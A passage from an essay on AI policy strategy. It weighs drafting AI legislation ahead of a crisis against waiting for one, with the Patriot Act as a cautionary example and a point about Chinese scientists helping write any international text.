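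Wiblin wants people to draft AI laws now for the same reason. He guesses that winning over Trump, or enough of Congress to override him, will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face hack. He expects that the lawmakers who then rush to act will know less about AI than those who work on it today. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti of Control AI urges governments to act before the next warning. The two positions are compatible, since a draft is useful in either case. But if a strategy depends on a disaster, the disaster might be too large to recover from, and campaigners will be tempted to exaggerate small incidents.

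A ready-made text can also carry bad ideas into law. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years, and many members had little time to read it. Publishing an AI text well before any crisis would give opponents time to find its faults. An international text needs the same scrutiny in China, and Chinese leaders would probably find it easier to accept within weeks of a shock if Chinese scientists had helped write it.
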